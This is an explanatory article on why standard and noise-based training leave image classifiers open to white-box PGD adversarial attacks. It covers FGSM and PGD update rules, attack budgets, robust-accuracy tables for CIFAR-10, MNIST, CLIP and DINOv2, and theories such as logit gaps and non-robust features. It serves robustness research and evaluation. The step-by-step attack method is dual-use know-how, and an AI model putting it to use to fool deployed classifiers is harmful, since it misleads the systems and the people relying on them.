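# Why standard training and simple noise-based training fail against white-box PGD attacks on image classifiers

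## What are white-box PGD attacks, standard training and noise-based training?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a set of animals and vehicles. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their numerical weights from labelled pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person still recognises it easily. In a well-known example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixels of a panda photograph by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image file can record. The network's output changed from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, figures that the University of Idaho's *Lecture 1 Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning*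 (2024) reproduces.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is a standard way of finding such changes for an attacker who can read the network's weights. Researchers test it mostly on three collections of labelled pictures:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits in shades of grey, 28 by 28 pixels each, with 10,000 images for testing.
- CIFAR-10 holds colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, again with 10,000 for testing.
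- ImageNet, which the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists as a popular large-scale image recognition data set, holds photographs and is by far the most demanding of the three.

### Images, scores and gradients

The network receives an image as a vector, or list of numbers. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has a red, a green and a blue value at each position, so it has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Below, "pixel value" means any one of these numbers. Image files store pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255, and many programs divide them by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

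The network uses this vector to compute one score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

Training requires a single number that measures how wrong the network is on an image, usually the cross-entropy loss. This loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. If the first of the three classes is correct, the loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.41. Swapping the first two logits lowers that class's probability to 0.24, so the network's answer is wrong and the loss rises to about 1.41.

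L(θ, x, y) is the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x with correct label y. Training computes the gradient of L with respect to the weights, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, which has one entry per pixel value. Slightly brightening a pixel raises the loss if its entry is positive, and slightly darkening it raises the loss if its entry is negative. Backpropagation computes both gradients, and each takes about the same amount of computation.

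### What the attacker knows and may change

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows and is allowed to do. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system. This strong assumption is meant to test the system against the worst adversary it could meet. The essential knowledge for PGD is the network's architecture and weights, which suffice to compute ∇ₓL. A white-box attacker also knows the defences, including any noise pattern built into the network.

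A black-box attacker lacks the network's weights and can at most send it images and read its outputs. In a transfer attack, a common black-box method, the attacker trains a substitute network, builds adversarial examples against it, and submits them to the target network.

The threat model also limits how far the image may change. For an original image x and an altered image x′, the usual limit is

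$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

An attack may change every pixel value at once, each up or down by at most the perturbation budget ε. The largest absolute change to any pixel value is the L∞ norm of the perturbation, so ε is called an L∞ budget. The allowed images form a box around the original, with sides of length 2ε.

The usual budget for CIFAR-10, also used in the public *CIFAR10 Challenge*, is 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The *MNIST Challenge*, run by Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), set the budget at 0.3, nearly a third of the full range. A change that large would be obvious in a photograph, but a person can still make out an MNIST digit because almost every pixel is either ink or blank paper. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) notes that with a budget above 0.5,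 an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can succeed.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist within the budget, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. With the same weights and budget, the MNIST Challenge network's robust accuracy was 96.36% under a one-step attack and 88.00% under the best submitted attack.

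### From FGSM to PGD

The one-step attack in that comparison is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to its direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other change within the budget could raise it further. For a neural network, linearity is an approximation that is good close to the original image and gets worse towards the edge of the box. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that the method's designers wanted speed and did not claim to find the best possible perturbation.

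PGD replaces the single large step with several small ones and computes the gradient afresh before each:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves the image back into the box whenever a step takes it outside. The full attack runs as follows.

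1. The attacker picks a random starting point in the box by adding to each pixel value a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. He computes the gradient at the current image and moves every pixel value by α in the direction of its sign.
3. He projects. Any value that now differs from the original by more than ε goes back to the nearest value that does not.
4. He clips. Any value below 0 or above the top of the scale goes back to that limit, since otherwise the result would not be an image at all. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the same requirement for FGSM.
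5. He repeats the last three operations until he has taken k steps, and submits the final image.

PGD-k means this attack with k steps. The name can be confusing because the attack performs gradient ascent on the loss, which is the same as gradient descent on the negative loss.

For example, a pixel with an original value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 must stay between 92 and 108 if the budget is 8. With a step size of 2, a random start at 106.5 and a gradient entry of +0.03, the first step raises the value to 108.5, and projection brings it back to 108. Clipping changes nothing because 108 is a valid value. The other pixels have also moved, and at the new image the gradient entry for this pixel is −0.002. The step uses only the sign of the entry, so the value still falls by the full 2, to 106, which is within both limits. FGSM, given a positive gradient at the original image, would have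 moved the value straight to 108 and left it there. If the original value had been 250, the budget would have allowed values up to 258, and clipping would have lowered that limit to 255.

Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of size 2 during training and 20 such steps for their hardest test. The Torchattacks library defaults to 10 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255 and a random start. In each case, the step size times the number of steps exceeds ε, so a pixel can move from its original value to the edge of the allowed range. An attacker can also rerun the attack from a new random point and keep the result that is worst for the classifier on each image.

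The case for using PGD as a test depends on a conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. As their main evidence, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended far apart in the box but with very similar losses. They conceded that there could still be isolated points with a far higher loss, which gradient methods would be unlikely to find.

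### Three training objectives

A network's robustness depends on the quantity that its training minimises over the weights θ, and this quantity differs between the three kinds of training. In the table, 𝔼 is an average and S is the set of changes that the budget allows.

| Training | Quantity to minimise | What picks the change to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, L(\theta, x, y)$ | Nothing: the image stays as it is |
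| Noise augmentation | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\, L(\theta, x+\eta, y)$ | A random draw η |
| Adversarial training | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ | A search for the most harmful δ in S |

Standard training minimises the average loss on the training images. It often includes random cropping and mirroring, but these reproduce variations found in ordinary photographs, not an attacker's changes. Noise augmentation minimises the average loss over images with random noise added. Adversarial training minimises the average of the *worst* loss that any change within the budget can cause on each image. Mądry and colleagues express this as a min-max problem, with an outer minimisation over weights and an inner maximisation over changes to the image.

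The inner maximisation, which appears only in the third row, is the attacker's problem, and PGD solves it approximately. Random noise also moves the image around its neighbourhood, but the second row uses the average loss over that neighbourhood, which can be far below the maximum. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 points in the box have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 10. The average is about 0.11, which would look like a success in noise-based training, but an attacker needs only the one point where the loss is 10.

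For noise that stays inside the box, the average loss can never exceed the maximum, so a network with a low worst-case loss also has a low average loss under such noise. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as minimising an upper bound on the expected loss under uniform noise between −ε and ε. But a low average loss under noise places no comparable limit on the worst-case loss.

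For each small batch of training images, adversarial training runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. This update might not reduce the worst-case loss, because a different perturbation may be the most harmful one afterwards. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it does if the loss function is smooth and the search for perturbations finds a true maximum, but neither condition quite holds for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the worst-case loss nevertheless fell steadily during training.

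Adversarial training with seven PGD steps adds seven gradient computations each time an image is used. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) put the computation required for adversarial training with strong attacks at 10 to 100 times that of standard training. Random noise requires only one draw from a random number generator, and much of the interest in noise-based training comes from that difference.

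### Four uses of noise

Researchers have used noise against adversarial examples in at least four ways, and a result for one does not apply to the others.

The simplest form of noise-based training is noise augmentation, shown in the second row of the table. Each time an image is used in training, the program adds new random numbers to its pixel values. These numbers usually follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), whose standard deviation σ sets the strength of the noise. Gaussian noise has no fixed limit, so a few pixels may change by much more than ε. After training, the network receives images without this added noise.

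Noise modelling learns the noise during training. Panda and Roy (2018), in *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training improves Adversarial Robustness*, keep a small set of noise patterns, each as large as an image, with one for each position in a training batch (64 in their illustrations). The program multiplies every training image by one of these patterns, pixel by pixel. The patterns' entries start as random numbers between 0.8 and 1. After each batch, the program updates both the patterns and the weights to lower the loss. An attacker changes pixels to raise the loss, so this objective has no inner maximisation either. At test time, the program multiplies every image by the average of the learned patterns, so the noise is no longer random. In Panda and Roy's white-box tests, the attacker knows this learned noise as well as the weights.

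Shafahi and colleagues combine Gaussian noise during training with a regulariser, a change to the objective that discourages some kinds of solution. One of their two regularisers, label smoothing, replaces the target "100% the correct class" with a less certain one:

$$y_{\text{warm}} = y_{\text{hot}} - a\left(y_{\text{hot}} - \tfrac{1}{N}\right),$$

where y_hot has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, N is the number of classes and a sets the strength. With ten classes and a = 0.75, the target is 32.5% for the correct class and 7.5% for each of the other nine. Their other regulariser, logit squeezing, adds to the loss a penalty β‖z‖, in which ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared logits in the batch. Both discourage the network from producing large differences between its scores. Any robustness that such a network shows belongs to the combination, and crediting it to the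 noise alone would be a mistake.

Noise can also be added at prediction time. Randomised smoothing makes many copies of the input image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. NIST counts this among the few defences that have held up, because it guarantees mathematically, for some of the test images, that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. That size is measured in the L2 norm, the Euclidean length of the change, whereas an L∞ budget limits the change per pixel. The two measures can differ greatly, since a change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 1.74.

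## How far does accuracy fall when a standard-trained classifier is attacked with PGD?

A residual network that Mądry and colleagues trained on clean images classified 92.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Under PGD-20 with a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, its accuracy fell to 0.8%. Both figures come from an experiment on capacity, which is roughly the number of weights in a network and limits how complicated a rule it can learn. The researchers trained each network design three times, on clean images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples, so differences in robustness within a design come from the training images.

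The CIFAR-10 networks came in two sizes. The "simple" network was a standard ResNet, a design in which shortcuts carry information past groups of layers. The "wide" network had layers ten times as wide. Both were trained on randomly cropped and mirrored images. The table gives the percentage of the 10,000 test images that each network classified correctly. All the attacks are white-box, with a budget of 8.

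| Network | Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Clean | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Wide | Clean | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Simple | FGSM examples | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide | FGSM examples | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Simple | PGD examples | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Wide | PGD examples | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

The simple network's 0.8% accuracy is about 80 correct images out of 10,000. Random guessing among ten classes would get about 1,000 right, so the attack pushes the network away from the correct answer rather than just making the images uninformative. In plots of the loss for single images, PGD raised the cross-entropy loss of ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks into the tens. A loss of 50 corresponds to a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²² for the correct class. On the PGD-trained networks, the plotted losses stayed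 below about 3.

The rows for FGSM training show that testing with a weak attack can overstate robustness. The wide network trained on FGSM examples scored 95.1% under FGSM, better than its 90.3% on clean images, yet PGD-7 fooled it on practically every image. The network had overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces, an effect known as label leaking. At smaller budgets, where the loss is closer to linear, FGSM finds much the same examples as PGD, and Mądry and colleagues consider it a reasonable attack to train on.

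On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, PGD-40 reduced a standard-trained network's accuracy from 99.2% to 0.0%. The network had two convolutional layers (32 and 64 filters) and a further layer of 1,024 units. Its accuracy under FGSM was 3.9%, but this figure varies a little between training runs, and Mądry and colleagues report 6.4% for another network of the same design. Training on FGSM examples raised accuracy under FGSM to 99.9%, but accuracy under PGD-40 was still 0.0%. After PGD training, the same design had 98.8% accuracy on clean digits and 93.2% under PGD-40.

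### Does a bigger network hold out better?

Mądry and colleagues conclude from these experiments that "capacity alone helps" against one-step attacks. Widening the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network raised its accuracy under FGSM from 27.5% to 32.7%, and they found a larger effect at smaller perturbation budgets. Under PGD-20, accuracy rose from 0.8% to 3.5%. On MNIST, doubling the filters in both convolutional layers raised accuracy under FGSM from 3.9% to 7.2% but left accuracy under PGD-40 at 0.0%.

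Even the small gain from width on CIFAR-10 is doubtful. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD-7 against one ordinarily trained wide network and tested the resulting images on a second, trained in the same way from different starting weights. The second network classified 0.0% of them correctly, compared with 4.1% under a direct white-box PGD-7 attack on such a network. Most of the images that survived the direct attack therefore probably had adversarial examples within the budget that PGD failed to find. Transferred images are not a stronger test in general, since the same test on two simple networks left accuracy at 6.6%, compared with 1.2% under direct attack.

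Capacity matters once training includes PGD examples. The wide network then had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 79.4% and 43.7% for the simple one. On MNIST, the smallest networks were accurate after ordinary training, but when trained on PGD examples they gave the same answer for every image. A robust network has to keep its answer constant over a whole box around each image, which requires a more complicated boundary between classes than separating only the images themselves.

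Mądry and colleagues also tried to build robustness into a network by hand. They had noticed that their PGD-trained MNIST networks used only three of the 32 filters in the first layer, each reduced to a single non-zero weight. Such a filter passes on a pixel's value only if it exceeds a threshold, so a small change to a pixel far below the threshold has no effect. They copied this and other learned features into networks without adversarially training them, but a simple PGD attack fooled these networks on every test image.

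### The CIFAR-10 leaderboard in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, allows the same comparison with newer networks. It keeps the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 but scores each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks, and lowers the score if someone has found a more damaging attack. As of 2 April 2026, a standard-trained WideResNet-28-10 ranked last of 99 entries, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

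The four published defences listed directly above the undefended network had robust accuracies of 0.00% to 1.35% and clean accuracies of 89% to 94%. The top entry, an adversarially trained network from 2024, had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, the latter only about one point below the undefended network's. The entry for Mądry and colleagues' own method had 44.04% robust and 87.14% clean accuracy. The improvement over that method required a much larger network and 300 million synthetic training images in addition to the CIFAR-10 data. No entry on the list was newer than 2024.

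AutoAttack's scores and PGD-20 accuracies are not interchangeable, but for ordinary training they agree closely: almost nothing survives either.

### Large pretrained networks at small budgets

CIFAR-10 networks are small by present standards, and 8/255 is a large perturbation limit. Attacking CLIP with a much smaller limit tests whether a large pretrained network does better. CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions. It classifies an image by comparing the image's features with those of sentences such as "This is a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest sentence. This lets it classify images from data sets it never trained on, which is called zero-shot classification.

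*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 2025) reports that the original CLIP ViT-B/32 model's average accuracy on 15 data sets fell from 64.77% on clean images to 5.14% under PGD-100 with a budget of 1/255. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 88.06% to 2.42%, although the budget was an eighth of the usual one for that data set. These figures come from an earlier paper by Yu and colleagues.

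CLIP seemed to retain some accuracy under PGD on a few data sets. It scored 26.11% on STL-10, a set of everyday objects on which its clean accuracy was 97.04%, and 19.88% on Caltech-101. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, these figures fell to 0.03% and 0.43%, and the average over all 15 sets was 0.09%, so PGD had evidently missed some adversarial examples. One likely reason is that its step size equalled the whole budget. A single step can then move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the allowed range, and the attack cannot make finer adjustments.

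The next table adds versions of the same model trained further on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. All figures are percentages averaged over the 15 data sets. Naghavian and Tavassolipour report the mean accuracy over budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, and the last column is calculated from that mean.

| Version of CLIP | Clean | PGD-100, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | PGD-100, mean of 2/255 and 4/255 |
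|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.77 | 5.14 | 0.09 | about 3 |
| Further training on clean images | 52.51 | 7.58 | 0.26 | about 6 |
| Further training on adversarial examples | 43.45 | 30.15 | 29.08 | about 11 |
| Naghavian and Tavassolipour's adversarial method | 53.75 | 34.91 | 33.51 | about 12 |

Further training on clean images left the model as vulnerable to AutoAttack as before. The two versions trained on adversarial examples kept about 30% accuracy or more under attack, even though the attack used in training took only two steps. Their PGD and AutoAttack accuracies differed by no more than about 1.5 percentage points, so PGD-100 was a fairly accurate test for them, but it overstated the robustness of the undefended model.

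### How accuracy falls as the budget grows

A larger perturbation budget ε allows every change that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows. For a network with standard training, most of the drop occurs at very small values of ε. The original CLIP lost about 60 of its 65 percentage points of accuracy as ε went from zero to 1/255, which left only about 5 points to lose at larger budgets.

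The adversarially trained versions also lost accuracy, but more gradually. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports results from a harder test, PGD-100 at 4/255, in which four adversarially trained versions of CLIP averaged between 2.31% and 8.65% accuracy over 15 zero-shot data sets. The weakest of them, TeCoA, had kept 28.87% at 1/255 in Naghavian and Tavassolipour's comparison, which used a slightly different collection of data sets. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar limit on MNIST, where their PGD-trained network did well up to its training budget of 0.3 and then failed abruptly.

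Below a budget of 1/255, the choice of training data can measurably affect accuracy under PGD, even without adversarial examples. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 on ImageNet photographs and had it imitate, in part, the predictions of a second network trained on data from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and so picks up outlines better than textures. The ResNet-34 trained this way was more accurate than an ordinary one under PGD at budgets up to 1/255, but less accurate on clean images (69.7% against 73.9%). Kihara and colleagues limit their claim to that range and did not test larger budgets or AutoAttack. The advantage has little bearing on security because an attacker who has to submit an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot make changes smaller than 1/255.

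If a model's accuracy levels off as the perturbation budget grows, the result needs checking. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports this pattern for Llama 3.2 Vision, a language model that also accepts images. Its accuracy fell under PGD at first, but the drop settled at around 10 percentage points as the perturbations became stronger. Llama 3.2 Vision is not an image classifier in the sense used here, and its different design may partly explain the result. But the plateau can't continue at every budget, because a budget of half the pixel range is enough to turn any picture grey. The model may have been stable over the range tested, or the attack may have been ineffective at using the larger budget.

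### Whether scale, data or architecture prevents the collapse

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found real benefits from scale, though not against PGD. They tested 36 image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, with changes that required no knowledge of the weights. These included random perturbations, geometric masks laid over the picture, common image corruptions and artistic renditions. The attack success rate, in per cent, followed the line

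$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images}).$$

This puts the attack's success rate at about 36% for the smallest training set and 23% for the largest. Some of that improvement is due to model size, because the models with more data also tended to be larger. The largest version of DINOv2, a family of networks that learn from images without labels, had the lowest rate, at 10.3%.

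Yet DINOv2 does badly when the attacker has its weights. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) tested four sizes of the model, from small to giant, against white-box PGD and calls it "extremely vulnerable". Here PGD altered the images to disrupt the features that DINOv2 computes, without targeting a particular classification, and this harms any classifier that relies on those features. *Beyond Classification* (2025) likewise found that plain PGD severely degraded the performance of the small version, which had coped well with blur, JPEG compression and conversion to greyscale.

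*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports one partial exception. It attacked detectors of machine-made images built on large pretrained networks with frozen weights. For the detector that used DINOv2, the success rate of white-box PGD never exceeded 62%. The paper attributes this to the stability of DINOv2's features, which is hard to reconcile with the other two results. Having only two possible outputs, real and fake, may make such a detector harder to fool than a classifier with a thousand classes. Even so, a detector that can be fooled up to 62% of the time is of little use against a determined attacker.

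Training without labels may make a network of a given size modestly more robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven networks trained without labels to one trained with them. All eight used the ResNet-50 design and ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The accuracy of the network trained with labels fell from 76.1% to an average of 34.5% across many attacks. Of the other seven, MoCoV3 did best under attack, falling from 74.6% to 40.5%, and SimCLR did worst, falling from 68.9% to 32.1%.

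These figures are not directly comparable with CLIP's, which are much lower. The average here includes universal perturbations, which apply the same pattern to every image and did less damage than perturbations computed for each image separately. An attacker would choose the most effective attack, so averaging over weak and strong attacks overstates the accuracy a network would keep in practice.

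Architecture made no consistent difference. Çağatan and colleagues compared the ResNet with a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. The transformer was more robust than the ResNet when trained with the DINO method and less robust when trained with MoCoV3.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested a broader set of designs in *Defense That Attacks*, using transfer attacks on ImageNet networks with a budget of 16/255. They made adversarial images on four small networks and tried them on eight larger ones, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. When all the networks had ordinary training, the larger ones classified 32.88% of the images correctly on average. Images made on adversarially trained small networks transferred better, and the average fell to 26.58%. The attack was designed to transfer between architectures and was not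 PGD. An attacker with the target's weights could also use these images, so their best attack would leave the larger networks no more accurate than they were here.

In these tests, no ordinarily trained classifier kept most of its accuracy under a strong white-box attack at 1/255 or above. Scale and better data clearly help with blur, masks and noise, but the large differences in accuracy under PGD are associated with adversarial training.

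### Random changes of the same size

For ordinary networks, damaging points seem to be rare in the box around an image, although a robust accuracy of 0% doesn't measure how common they are. Mądry and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between pairs of points that PGD had found. The loss dropped by a constant factor towards the middle of each line, but everywhere on the line it stayed considerably higher than at a random point in the box.

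Random noise of the same size therefore usually does little harm, and a collapse under PGD does not predict poor results with a grainy camera or a compressed file. FGSM and PGD do much more damage because they choose the directions of all the pixel changes jointly, using the network's gradients. The size of the perturbation does not explain the difference, since choosing each direction in FGSM by coin toss would leave the L∞ and Euclidean size the same, apart from any clipping.

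## Why does standard training leave a classifier so easy to attack?

A standard-trained network's scores can change a lot when many pixels each change slightly, and the training loss doesn't penalize this. The simplest example is a linear classifier.

### How small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, so its score for an image x is wᵀx. An attacker with budget ε raises the score most by moving every pixel value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by

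$$w^\top\big(x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w)\big)-w^\top x=\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|=\varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. Goodfellow and colleagues built their explanation of adversarial examples on this formula. The budget per pixel stays the same as images get larger, but the change in the score grows with n. With ε = 8/255 and an average weight of 0.01, the score shifts by about 1 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) and by about 47 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values). In practice the growth is usually slower, because programs tend to start training with smaller weights when there are more inputs. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the shift still grows in proportion to √n.

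Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though nonlinear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Designers choose components such as the ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, partly because nearly linear networks are easier to train.

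A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and computes a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from an image to its FGSM version and found that it crossed many regions, more per unit of length than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, but it rules out only the strict version, in which a single linear function covers the whole path. An attack can still succeed across many regions if the slope keeps much the same direction from one to the next.

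### The logit gap and the gradient gap

Shafahi and colleagues turned the linear argument into an estimate of how large a perturbation an image can withstand. Let z_y be the logit of the correct class and z_j that of another class. A small change δ shifts each logit by approximately δ times its gradient, so the answer flips when

$$z_y+\delta^\top\nabla_x z_y \;<\; z_j+\delta^\top\nabla_x z_j .$$

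The most damaging one-step change is δ = −ε sign(∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_j). Substituting this into the inequality gives the smallest budget that flips the label:

$$\varepsilon_L \approx \frac{z_y-z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_j\rVert_1}.$$

The numerator is the logit gap, which is the correct class's logit minus its rival's. The denominator, which Shafahi and colleagues call the gradient gap, is the sum of the absolute differences between the two logits' gradients. It corresponds to Σ|wᵢ| in the linear classifier.

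Suppose the logit gap is 10 and the gradient gap is 2,000, or about 0.65 per pixel value on average for a CIFAR-10 image. The estimated budget needed to close the logit gap is 10/2,000 = 0.005, or about 1.3/255. At the usual budget of 8/255, the attack could shift the difference between the logits by about 63, more than six times the gap. With the same logit gap, the gradient gap would have to be below about 319 for the attack to fail.

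To check the estimate, Shafahi and colleagues predicted accuracy as the share of test images for which ε_L exceeded the budget, then compared it with the accuracy they measured under two one-step attacks. One attack raised the cross-entropy loss, and the other worked on the logits directly. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Budget | Predicted | One step on the loss | One step on the logits |
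|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 0.0 | 13.33 | 10.64 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 54.97 | 56.22 | 55.57 |
| MNIST, standard | 0.3 | 0.0 | 7.05 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.3 | 56.73 | 95.25 | 95.41 |

For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the predicted 0.0% is probably closer to the true robust accuracy than the measured 13.33%, since PGD reduces the accuracy of such networks to almost zero. For the adversarially trained network, the estimate overstates robust accuracy as much as the one-step attacks do. Shafahi and colleagues put the accuracy of adversarial training under iterative white-box attacks at about 47%.

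The estimate fits much worse on MNIST, where it is nearly 39 points too low for the adversarially trained network. It uses only the slope at the original image, but the MNIST budget is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget, and a steep slope can flatten out long before the edge of the box. This is especially likely in adversarially trained MNIST networks, because their first layer filters out changes below a threshold. Mądry and colleagues' comparable network also stayed accurate under PGD-40, so the weakness of the one-step attack cannot explain the mismatch.

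### Why the loss does not correct this

Robustness depends on the ratio of the two gaps, but cross-entropy on clean images depends only on the logits. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss without making the network any harder to attack. For example, doubling the weights of a network's last layer doubles both gaps. In the illustration, they would become 20 and 4,000. The loss would fall, but a budget of 0.005 would still flip the label.

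The loss is also close to zero once the logit gap is large. With ten classes and a correct-class logit at least 10 above every other, the loss is at most about 0.0004, which leaves gradient descent very little to correct on that image. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training shrinks both the logit gap and the gradient gap, but the gradient gap much more, so its robustness does not come from a larger logit gap.

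Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with enough hidden units, unlike a linear classifier, can keep its output constant around each training image and still give different images different answers. Standard training does not require this. The loss falls whenever the network uses a pattern that helps predict labels, even if a small change to the image can reverse that pattern.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, worked this out for an artificial problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one strong feature and d weak ones:

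$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim \mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

The strong feature matches the label with probability p, say 95%. Each weak feature is a random number from a bell curve whose centre lies a small distance η from zero, on the correct side. With d = 3,072 weak features and η = 3/√d ≈ 0.054, one weak feature predicts the label only about 52% of the time. But the average of all d weak features has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. The average therefore predicts the label about 99.9% of the time, which is better than the strong feature. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on the average.

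An attacker with a budget of 2η, about 0.11 here, can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. Their average then lies three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The same budget barely affects the strong feature, which has to move by more than 1 to change sign.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, in this setting, a standard linear classifier (a support vector machine) that minimises the ordinary loss has over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, provided that η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. If the classifier minimises the worst-case loss instead, it relies on the strong feature, and both accuracies equal p for any budget below 1. These results hold for the loss over the whole distribution, so more examples would not change them.

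### Non-robust features in real images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the same kind of weak but useful signal in photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change:

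$$\mathbb E\,[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in S}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the correct label on ordinary images but becomes unreliable when an attacker slightly perturbs them. For a cat, a tail or a pair of ears would be a plausible robust feature, while a non-robust one might be a faint pattern that people never notice.

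In one experiment, they trained networks on images that looked mislabelled. For each training image, they chose a target class and used a small targeted attack to make a standard-trained network assign the image to that class. They then labelled the image with the target class, so the training set might contain what looked like a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified images with correct labels.

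| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

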